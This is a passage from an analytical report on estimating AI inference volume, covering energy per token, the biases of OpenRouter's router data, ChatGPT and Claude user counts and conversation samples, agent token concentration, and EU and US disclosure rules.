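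Converting watt-hours into tokens adds another wide range. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that an output token takes 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, so 0.24 watt-hours would produce between 120 and 2,400 tokens. DeepSeek's figures for one day support energy use per token towards the lower end of that estimate. If each of its 1,814 chips drew the 1,453 watts that Epoch AI assumes for an H100, the service used about 0.0004 watt-hours per output token, including the energy for reading prompts.

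National electricity figures are too broad for this method. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the roughly 65 terawatt-hours AI used in the United States in 2024 could have produced about 350 times as many tokens as the world used that year. They suggest that hardware, not energy, limited usage, but a hardware shortage can't explain the gap because AI hardware had already consumed that electricity. Training, recommendation systems and other AI workloads presumably used much of the power, and the estimate of world usage, about a trillion tokens a day, may have been too low.

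An outsider would need the mean energy per prompt and the number of prompts to calculate the total energy of the Gemini apps. Google's figure is a median, and the mean could be much higher. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and the rest used 5, the mean would be 0.72, three times the median. A billion prompts a day would then take an average of 30 megawatts instead of 10, and ten billion would take 300 instead of 100. Elsworth and colleagues had to count the prompts to calculate the energy per prompt, but Google did not publish the count.

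## Records from an API router

OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from developers' software to hundreds of AI models, publishes daily token counts for each model. The counts are good evidence of how OpenRouter's customers behave, such as whether they switch when a new model comes out, but most AI traffic doesn't go through a router, so they are poor evidence of model developers' market shares or the total volume of inference.

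### What OpenRouter records and publishes

A developer who wants to use models from five companies would normally need five accounts and code for five interfaces. OpenRouter offers them all through one account and one interface. The developer chooses a model, and OpenRouter's software can pick among the companies that run it based on price and speed, or switch to another model if the first is unavailable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit. According to *The State of AI*, an announcement from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenRouter served over 5 million developers by late 2025, and its annual volume had grown from roughly 10 trillion tokens to more than 100 trillion.

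For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of input and output tokens, the delay, and whether the model called a tool, such as a search engine. The public sees only totals, by model, task, language and prompt length. In a note on its rankings, OpenRouter says that its leaderboard counts tokens, its market-share chart counts requests, and neither measures users or spending. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* has also described the market-share chart as showing token share, so what a figure from the chart measures may depend on which version it came from.

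The list of top apps includes only public apps that agree to be tracked in exchange for a 1% discount. Janitor AI, a role-play service, came first in one version of the list.

### The study of 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of billions of requests, most of them from November 2024 to November 2025. All the authors worked for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter. The study advises developers to integrate several models and choose the best for each job. OpenRouter benefits if developers believe they need many different models, because it earns a percentage of what customers spend through it.

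The study had no access to the text of prompts or answers. It determined what people used the models for from labels that OpenRouter had produced by running a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts. The classifier suggested topics based on up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The study dropped topics with a confidence score below 0.5 and grouped the rest into categories such as programming, role-play and translation. Consistent labels are available only from May 2025.

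Selection bias is a more serious problem than sample size, since 0.25% of billions of requests is easily enough. OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to it in return for a discount, and a hospital or a bank has much more reason to refuse than a hobbyist does. The 1,000-character limit covers about 250 tokens of English, while programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens, so the classifier often receives only about 1% of the text. Coding agents typically begin each request with fixed instructions, so the label may often describe the app rather than the user's task.

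The table shows the main changes the study found. The starting dates differ, because some records go back further than others.

| Measure | Earlier | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens handled by reasoning models | negligible (early 2025) | over 50% |
| Average prompt | about 1,500 tokens (early 2024) | over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output, including reasoning | about 150 tokens (early 2024) | about 400 tokens |
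| Programming's share of tokens | about 11% (early 2025) | over 50% |
| Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens | 1.2% (lowest week, late 2024) | nearly 30% in some weeks |
| Asia's share of spending | about 13% (late 2024) | about 31% |

The first row counts every token that a reasoning model handled, including the prompt, so it doesn't mean that half of all tokens were reasoning tokens. With 6,000 tokens going in and 400 coming out, all output, including reasoning, was only about 6% of the total.

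OpenRouter's ratio of input to output tokens, about 15 to 1, is also unusual. On the day DeepSeek described, its models processed only 3.6 input tokens for each output token. DeepSeek's traffic included its own chatbot, whose users mostly type short questions, whereas OpenRouter's customers send a lot of code. An output token takes much more chip time than an input token, so applying OpenRouter's ratio to a chatbot would underestimate the hardware it needs.

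Programming's share of usage depends on whether one counts tokens or requests. In the study, programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming made up half of all tokens, it would therefore have made up only 20% to 25% of requests. The token share better reflects compute use, while the request share better reflects what people do with AI.

Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight (openly released) models handled. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose these models for fiction because they have fewer content restrictions. Role-play's share of all tokens is less certain. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens and about 58% of role-play tokens, which implies that role-play made up roughly 30% of the total. Demirer and colleagues, who used OpenRouter's published category data, put it at about 15%. The gap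 may be partly because the two papers cover somewhat different weeks, and because Aubakirova and colleagues leave prompts with no clear category out of most of their charts. Both papers put programming at about half of all tokens, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on OpenRouter's own labels.

The geographical figures use customers' billing addresses, so a multinational company that pays from one office appears in only one country. They measure spending, although the study's discussion describes them as token demand. English made up 83% of tokens by detected language. If Asian customers' share of tokens was close to their 31% share of spending, much of their use must have been in English, perhaps because programmers often write code and instructions in English wherever they live.

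### How much do customers respond to price?

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's usage against its average price and found almost no relationship. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. They concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers. Suppose two models are equally popular, but one is better and costs ten times as much. The plot would show no effect of price, even if the better model would lose most of its customers to an equally good but cheaper competitor.

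Demirer and colleagues got around much of this problem by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model at different prices. Closed models are no use for this, because they cost nearly the same everywhere. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + speed, delay and context length + model-and-day effect + model-and-provider effect

The model-and-day effect removes anything that changes a model's popularity on a given day. The model-and-provider effect removes lasting differences between the companies that run it, such as reputation. β then measures whether a company gains traffic when its price falls relative to the others. With 32,539 daily observations, the estimate of β was −0.55 with controls only for the date and the provider's speed, delay and context length. It was −1.08 with an added control for the model, and −1.11 in the full version. At −1.11,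 a company that cuts its price by 10% handles about 12% more tokens and takes in about 1% more revenue.

This estimate is much better, but its scope is narrower. Most of the extra traffic presumably comes from other companies running the same model, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price. OpenRouter's software also picks cheap providers automatically for customers who allow it, which may account for some of the measured response. The authors conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending on inference in the short run. They leave open whether cheaper models raise it over several years, as businesses find new uses for them.

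*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper with more detailed OpenRouter data, raises a separate problem with the finding by Demirer and colleagues that the average price per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens. They could see only list prices, so their average would miss any fall in what customers actually paid as caching spread.

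### Switching after a release

Router data is most useful in the days after a company releases a model, because it shows the old and new models alongside their competitors. Fradkin (2025) found that new models gain users quickly and that their usage settles within weeks. The later paper by Demirer and colleagues extended this work with case studies running from 20 days before a release to 20 days after.

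When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that Google had released earlier that month, had gained users without a clear drop in usage of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on a workshop where Fradkin presented the research, concludes more generally that demand for new models rarely comes from other developers' customers.

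That may hold over a few weeks, but the rankings changed a lot over longer periods. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month. Those ten handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. These comparisons also assume that nothing else affected usage at the same time, such as a large new customer joining OpenRouter in the week of a release.

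Customers who leave OpenRouter also disappear from the data. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many of each model's users came back in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, far more than among later groups. They argue that these models were the first to solve a problem those users had. This is plausible, but a customer who finds the right model also has a good reason to buy it directly from its developer and stop paying OpenRouter's fee. The study would count that customer as having stopped using the model, so loyalty could be higher than it appears.

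### Checking the router against a cloud company's records

Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which show how much each business used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's, many of which are startups building apps. Patterns that appear in both sets of records are therefore more likely to hold elsewhere.

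Most usage goes to models well below the best available. On OpenRouter in December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index of test results, while the top model scored over 0.7. The researchers found that demand on Azure wasn't concentrated on the most capable models either.

The Azure records give less support to the idea that each developer needs many models. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of businesses used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than using different models for different tasks. Fradkin had found that using several models was common among apps on OpenRouter, but his data covered only the largest apps that agreed to be tracked. With fuller records, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that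 only 35.8% of OpenRouter's applications used two or more models in April 2026, the last month of its data. So a typical OpenRouter customer uses one model, even though customers as a group use a wide range.

Data from Azure can't confirm OpenRouter's market shares, because Google's models weren't on sale on Azure, Anthropic's arrived only after the period studied, and nearly all usage there was of OpenAI's models. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating the shares on OpenRouter as representative of the global market. Lisk (2026), who studied how customers substitute one model for another on OpenRouter, likewise limits the findings to that platform.

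### Why the rankings are not market shares

In November 2025, OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day, or 31 trillion over 30 days. That was about 2% of the monthly total Google announced in October. Google's API traffic is a fairer comparison because it excludes Search and the Gemini app. The table uses weekly OpenRouter totals from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* and Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Token counts are in trillions.

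| Date | OpenRouter, one week | OpenRouter, over 30 days | Google's APIs, over 30 days | OpenRouter as a share of Google's APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 7.18 | 31 | 302 (October) | 10% |
| June 2026 | 47.1 | 202 | 821 (May) | 25% |
| October 2026 | 172 | 737 | 1,382 | 53% |

By late November 2026, OpenRouter's weekly total had reached 210 trillion tokens, 29 times its level a year earlier. Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October. OpenRouter's growth therefore largely reflects its success in winning traffic, and is a poor measure of how fast inference is growing worldwide.

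A large sample can still be unrepresentative. In October 2025, OpenAI's API was processing more than eight times as many tokens as OpenRouter handled a month later for all developers combined. Yet OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter in the twelve months that the French business site JDN examined in *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). JDN suggests that OpenAI's customers mostly buy directly from OpenAI.

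OpenRouter's data probably overstate the share of large open-weight models, because a router is much more useful when many companies sell the same model than when only one does. More than 40 companies offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The data may understate the share of small open-weight models, because people often run them on their own machines and routers don't record that use.

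Free offers can also move the rankings. xAI was the leading developer on OpenRouter from September to November 2025, when some apps were giving away its models, and it later dropped out of the top five. Because of the giveaways, Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming use by model developer. But free models don't explain the rise of Chinese developers in 2026. JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, while Chinese models as a whole reached nearly two-thirds in July. In 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues had written that open-weight models, Chinese or not, had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%.

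A single model can also account for a large share of the total. In the week to 22 November 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion tokens, 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and accounted for more than half of that week's growth. The public figures don't show whether this came from thousands of new customers or a few very large ones.

Press reports comparing Chinese and US usage add another distortion. Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper, reported that in one week of October usage of Chinese models rose 51% to 86.7 trillion tokens and usage of US models rose 17% to 19.0 trillion. Those increases add up to about 32 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's total rose by only 6 trillion. The national figures almost certainly cover only the models near the top of the ranking, so a country's total jumps when one more of its models makes the list. Otherwise, the remaining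 models would have had to lose a combined 26 trillion tokens that week. The national figures that Yicai Global gave for the November week also match the top nine models alone, which leaves out 38% of the tokens.

Even an accurate share of tokens would be a poor guide to a model's share of spending. DonanımHaber reports that V4.1 Flash's average price on OpenRouter is about $0.0094 per million input tokens, after caching, and $0.65 per million output tokens. If customers sent 15 input tokens for each output token, as in the 2025 study, the model's 65 trillion tokens cost them about $3.2 million. At Claude Sonnet 4's average price in 2025, $1.94 per million tokens, the same money would have bought 1.7 trillion tokens, less than 1% of OpenRouter's weekly total.

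Some researchers use router data to estimate how much traffic a company could serve. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) divides each provider's weekly tokens on OpenRouter by how fast it generates text. By this method, a provider with 1 trillion tokens a week and a speed of 50 tokens a second would be generating about 33,000 answers at once. That assumes all the tokens are output. If only one in 16 is, the figure falls to about 2,000. Both figures exclude customers who buy from the provider directly, so a company that sells little through OpenRouter would appear to have hardly any capacity, even if it runs many chips.

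## Counts of users and samples of conversations

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to OpenAI. Counts like this show how far AI has spread, and samples of conversations show what people use it for. Neither helps much in estimating compute, because a few people running AI agents can use more compute than a far larger number asking short questions.

### What companies count as a user

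*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the user counts OpenAI has announced since 2023. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gives user counts for OpenAI's competitors.

| Service | Users announced | Active within | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100 million | a week | November 2023 |
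| ChatGPT | 400 million | a week | February 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 800 million | a week | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT | over 900 million | a week | February 2026 |
| ChatGPT | over 1 billion | a week | late August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | a week | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | a month | August 2026 |
| Meta AI | over 1 billion | a month | autumn 2025 |
| Perplexity | over 100 million | a month | April 2026 |

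Claude is missing from the table because Anthropic's reports on its use give percentages of conversations, not a number of users.

TVN24 warns that the weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable. Gemini would average about 230 million weekly users if each of its billion monthly users opened the app in only one week of the month, and a billion if they all opened it every week. ChatGPT was therefore probably ahead at the end of August, but the figures don't show by how much.

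Adding the counts together overstates the number of people, because many people use several services. The counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI add up to 3.2 billion users, but if everyone who used Gemini or Meta AI also used ChatGPT, the number of people would be about 1.2 billion.

Products that contain AI make the word "user" looser still. The 2.5 billion people who see Google's AI Overviews each month may only have wanted a search result. OpenAI's own claims show how much the definition matters, since ChatGPT or its maker passed "a billion users" three times in 2026:

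- In May, ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* (2026) attributes this to Sensor Tower, an outside firm that estimates app use.
- On 31 July, OpenAI said that its "models" reached more than a billion active users. CTV News quotes the statement, which gives no period.
- In August, ChatGPT itself reached a billion weekly users. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* explains that the July claim had included people who reached OpenAI's models through other companies' products.

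The number of accounts also differs from the number of people. Someone with personal and work accounts may count twice, and a family that shares one account counts once. People have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024, and a company can presumably recognise such visitors only by their device or browser. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines active users as those who sent a message in the previous seven days, and its charts exclude anyone under 18. The headline count may follow a different rule.

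A weekly count can also rise when few new people join. ChatGPT took more than ten months to go from 800 million to a billion weekly users, then added another 200 million in about two months. Around the time it reached a billion, OpenAI removed the limits on ordinary text chats for free accounts. People who had used ChatGPT once or twice a month may have started using it every week.

OpenAI's counts of paying users also differ in what they include. It reported over 50 million subscribers in February and over 100 million paying users in December, but the December figure includes business accounts and the February figure left out 9 million of them. If they are included in both, the increase was about 1.7-fold rather than twofold.

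### OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, uses exact totals for all messages on consumer plans. Daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. The later figure is about 26 messages a week for each of ChatGPT's 700 million users.

To find out what the messages were about, the team randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then labelled each message by topic and purpose, taking some of the earlier conversation into account. No researcher read any of the messages. The model was GPT-5, according to forklightning, the newsletter of co-author David Deming.

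Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. The number of work-related messages more than tripled in a year, but their share fell from 47% to 27% because personal use grew eightfold. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, compared with about half of the tokens on OpenRouter.

Chatterji and colleagues also compare this with a study of Claude, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. The two percentages have different denominators, but even if every programming message on ChatGPT was for work, programming would make up only about 15% of its work messages. That is less than half of Claude's figure, which suggests that the two products attract different users.

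As in the OpenRouter study, the sample's exclusions matter much more than random error, which would shift the 4.2% by only about 0.04 percentage points. The sample excludes business and education plans, people under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. If these groups sent a fifth of all messages and 10% of their messages concerned programming, the true share would be 5.4%, a change about 30 times larger than the random error.

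The sampling method may also favour short conversations. A conversation with 100 messages had the same chance of selection as one with two, and each contributed a single message. The researchers adjusted their weights for changes in the sampling rate over time. Unless the weights also correct for length, the percentages are closer to shares of conversations than of messages.

OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but still covers only individual plans. It excludes Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. This gap was minor in 2024, before Codex existed, but is now serious.

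### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic (2026) covers agents better in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, but this one samples conversations every day. Claude labels the conversations by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts, as Anthropic explained in the January edition.

Conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a sixth produced code or other technical work. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends.

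The June edition also compares how many tokens different kinds of work used, which *How People Use ChatGPT* does not. Among work conversations, building an app typically took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth as many. Building an app therefore typically took at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. The difference in compute is harder to judge, because Anthropic doesn't adjust the token counts for model size.

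The number of prompts can be even more misleading. A blog post written in chat or Cowork typically took 13 exchanges, while in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Counting prompts would make the Claude Code session look much smaller, though the agent may have done as much work or more. Claude Code also ran on Opus, the larger and more expensive type of model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork.

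Anthropic linked these records to a survey of about 9,700 users, after excluding people with fewer than five sessions. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. Among ChatGPT users with names typical of one gender, slightly more than half had feminine names in June 2025. Survey respondents may differ from Claude's other users, but the difference between the two companies' figures is large enough that findings about one company's users shouldn't be applied to another's.

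### What outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes aggregated data and a description of each variable in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which anyone may download and reuse. The 2025 paper prints most of the instructions given to the labelling model. Outside researchers can therefore recalculate trends, look for inconsistencies between editions, and run the published instructions on conversations that people have made public.

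Nobody outside the companies can draw a new sample or compare the labels with the original messages. OpenAI's researchers couldn't make that comparison either, because privacy rules kept them from reading the messages. They tested the classifiers on public conversations instead. If people write differently when they expect privacy, the test could miss errors. United Nations University says classifiers may also perform poorly on nuanced or multilingual conversations. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English.

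Anthropic's token figures are multiples of the median conversation, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of that conversation in tokens. Readers can tell that apps take more tokens than explanations, but they can't work out how many tokens Claude processed for either.

### What surveys count as use

Surveys don't rely on the developers, and they can reach people who don't use AI at all. Their results depend heavily on what they ask. For example, the US Census Bureau's regular business survey used to ask whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover use in any business function.

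Suppose that 10 of every 100 firms use AI in what they make or sell, and another 10 use it only for office work such as marketing. The old question would give an adoption rate of 10% and the new one 20%, so joining the two series into one line would show a sudden rise even though no firm had changed what it did.

A higher rate is also weak evidence of how much each firm uses AI. In nationally representative US data that TechInformed describes, nearly 60% of the firms that used AI in any business function used it in only one to three. TechInformed contrasts this with an OpenAI study of organisations, in which more than half of active ChatGPT users did documentation or technical writing with it in a given week. The first figure is a share of firms, while the second is a share of people who already use ChatGPT. If one employee in a firm of 1,000 used ChatGPT, a survey of businesses would count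 the whole firm as using AI, while a survey of its workers would give an adoption rate of 0.1%.

Surveys of individuals vary in the same way. Chatterji and colleagues cite a survey by Bick and others that found 28% of US adults used ChatGPT in late 2024. That is roughly 74 million people, about a quarter of the 300 million weekly users OpenAI reported worldwide that December. If some of the 74 million used it less than once a week, the American share of weekly users was smaller.

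PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 83%, from its own research, but this is the share of AI users who had tried ChatGPT at least once. If half of all adults used AI, that would be about 42% of adults.

People may also misremember how much they use AI, be reluctant to admit using it, or not realise that a product contains it. Chatterji and colleagues expect some bias in self-reported use for reasons like these. Company logs avoid this bias but cover only the company's own customers.

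### One agent task and thousands of chats

The token counts in this example are hypothetical. A short chat consists of a 50-token question and a 150-token answer. A coding agent works through 100 steps, and at each step it reads 2,000 new tokens from files and test results and writes 1,000 tokens. At every step the system also sends the model everything that came before, which it has cached.

| Tokens counted | Short chat | Agent task | Short chats equal to one task |
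|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 150 | 100,000 | 670 |
| Output and new input | 200 | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| All tokens, including cached | 200 | 15.2 million | 76,000 |

The middle row is the best rough guide to arithmetic, but it understates the difference because it leaves out the effect of context length. The agent has an average of 150,000 tokens in its context, and for the model described in the first section, a context of 120,000 tokens doubles the arithmetic per token. With this effect included, one agent task would take as much arithmetic as about 3,400 short chats on the same model.

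In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 990 each have ten short chats a day, and the other ten each give an agent five tasks a day.

| | Chat users | Agent users | Agent users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Chats or tasks a day | 9,900 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Tokens a day, excluding cached | 2 million | 15 million | 88% |

A random sample of 1,000 conversations from this service would contain about five agent tasks, and a report based on it would describe a service used almost entirely for short questions. If ten more people started using agents as heavily, the number of users would rise by 1% and the number of tokens by 88%.

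OpenAI's announcements show a similar gap on a much larger scale. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI later reported more than 900 million users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute. The number of users had grown by about an eighth, while API traffic had grown 2.5-fold. Most of that traffic presumably came from other companies' software, whose users aren't included in ChatGPT's count.

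### How much of the output comes from agents

The best evidence of concentration comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by researchers at OpenAI and three universities. It compares output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT over 28 days.

| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People on individual plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
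| People on business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

On individual plans, the average Codex user therefore generated more than 16 times as many tokens through Codex alone as the average user generated through both products combined. The multiple was lower on business plans, about 3.7, because many more people on them used Codex, so the overall average already included a lot of agent work.

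These figures don't directly measure the heaviest users' share, because some Codex users do very little with it and some people use ChatGPT heavily without Codex. The division between the products is also blurred, since 22% of ChatGPT's turns used an outside tool, compared with 60% of Codex's. Ranking all accounts by tokens would almost certainly show more concentration than dividing them by product.

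OpenAI's staff show how far use can grow once nearly everyone has adopted AI. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. This is a rare public sign of growth in internal inference, but Johnston and colleagues report the growth as a multiple of the earlier level, so it can't be converted into a share of OpenAI's compute.

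Use varies widely even among these employees. Vaughan (2026), in a summary with the same main title as the paper, reports that the median worker ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day. The worker at the 99th percentile ran it for 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. OpenAI does not limit its employees' AI use, so people who pay for it probably run fewer agents.

The gap in usage between companies is also growing, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. In June 2026 the top tenth of business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. If all customers had the same number of users, and every customer outside the top tenth was typical, the top tenth would generate 48% of the tokens. However, OpenAI chooses the top tenth each month by the same measure it then compares, so some gap is guaranteed,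 and a company with one unusually large project could enter the group for a single month.

Message counts explain only part of such gaps. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, found a 3.5-fold difference per worker between firms at the 95th percentile and typical firms. The number of messages accounted for 36% of the difference, and OpenAI attributed most of the rest to more complex use. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that business customers' ChatGPT messages grew eightfold in a year, while the reasoning tokens each organisation used through the API grew 320-fold. Reasoning token use started from a very low base because reasoning models were new, but a count of messages would not have shown that growth.

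As The Next Web (2026) points out, all the statistics in the Codex paper come from OpenAI, which profits if businesses believe that everyone is moving to agents. The general pattern is still credible because, in Anthropic's separate data, some kinds of work also use many times more tokens than others. The exact percentages are less certain because nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce them.

The paper's token shares probably understate how much of the processing agents account for, because they count only output and agents tend to read far more than they write. The shares also leave out the API, where one company's software can send requests all day without anyone opening ChatGPT or Codex. Counts of people would not include this automated use, which Anthropic found dominated its own API traffic.

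## What laws require and what researchers propose

No EU or US law requires an AI developer to report how many tokens its models process or how it divides its compute between training and inference. Existing rules cover related facts, such as a model's training compute or a data centre's electricity use, and most of this information goes to regulators, not the public. Companies already record many of the missing numbers for billing and planning, so the harder problems are agreeing on definitions, protecting secrets and checking the results.

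### What European regulators receive

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time they used for training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from compute. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur adds in its guide *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers must keep this documentation up to date. The law firm White & Case writes in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* that the duty doesn't apply to businesses that only deploy someone else's model.

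The Act doesn't limit the energy figure to training, so it could also cover inference. But the provider of an openly released model can't measure the electricity that other people use to run it. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice avoids this problem by requiring the energy used only for training. For inference, it requires only the amount of computation for a benchmark task. Like Google's energy figure for a typical prompt, this is an amount per task, so no one can calculate a total from it without knowing the number of tasks.

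Providers give this documentation to EU and national regulators on request. Businesses that build on a model receive separate documentation under Annex XII of the EU AI Act. It describes what the model does and how to integrate it but doesn't include compute or energy.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, even if the model falls below the training compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act includes the number of registered end users among the criteria for this decision. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. These criteria are for decisions about individual models and do not provide a regular count of users. Like other user counts, they are also a poor guide to compute.

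The Code of Practice also touches on internal inference. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company's reports under the Code must describe how it has used a model, including to develop and evaluate other models. The Code doesn't specify what information about internal use the company must give, so a description without numbers could be enough.

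Separate EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use every year. The EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals. Even a regulator who sees the figure for one site can't tell how much of the electricity went to AI, let alone to inference. The rules don't cover sites outside the EU, where developers run much of their compute.

### What American regulators receive

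California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state could use these reports to collect figures on internal inference, but the law doesn't require any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also involves regular private reports, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both laws are about catastrophic risk, and neither requires developers to report token totals or shares of compute.

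A federal proposal would have produced better data on capacity. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations or had computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At 16-bit precision, such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s. The department would have learned which companies had the largest clusters, but not how much of each cluster served customers. The proposal never took effect. It depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order's compute threshold, like the one in the AI Act, did not address inference.

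| Rule | Closest information to inference or use | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation | Training compute and energy | Regulators, on request | Nothing |
| EU systemic-risk criteria | Registered business and end users | European Commission | Which models it designates |
| EU Code of Practice | How the company has used the model | EU AI Office | Summaries, in some cases |
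| EU data-centre rules | Electricity use at each site | National and EU authorities | National and EU totals |
| California and New York laws | Risks from internal use | State regulators | Each company's general approach |
| US proposal (lapsed) | Planned training runs and large clusters | Commerce Department | Nothing |

The public learns more from securities filings than from any of these rules, but only about companies that sell shares.

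### Measuring compute by use

Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure how many computing operations go to each of their seven categories, which include internal inference and external deployment. They consider this fairly feasible because companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan capacity. Companies would still need to assign each use to a category, and Chan and colleagues suggest two classifiers for this, one to label the jobs that staff submit to a computing cluster and one to label logs from internal chats and agents.

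A company would probably need both cluster records and request logs to measure its internal inference. Suppose customers and staff share 1,000 chips that all run the same model. The cluster records would show one large serving job. If the request logs showed that staff requests took 20% of the chip time, the company should count 200 of the chips as internal inference. The logs could also separate AI research from office work.

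It is unclear which category covers a model that writes training data, because the paper's only examples of internal inference are coding and research agents.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how much of a company's research budget pays for compute instead of people:

capital share = research and development compute costs / all research and development spending

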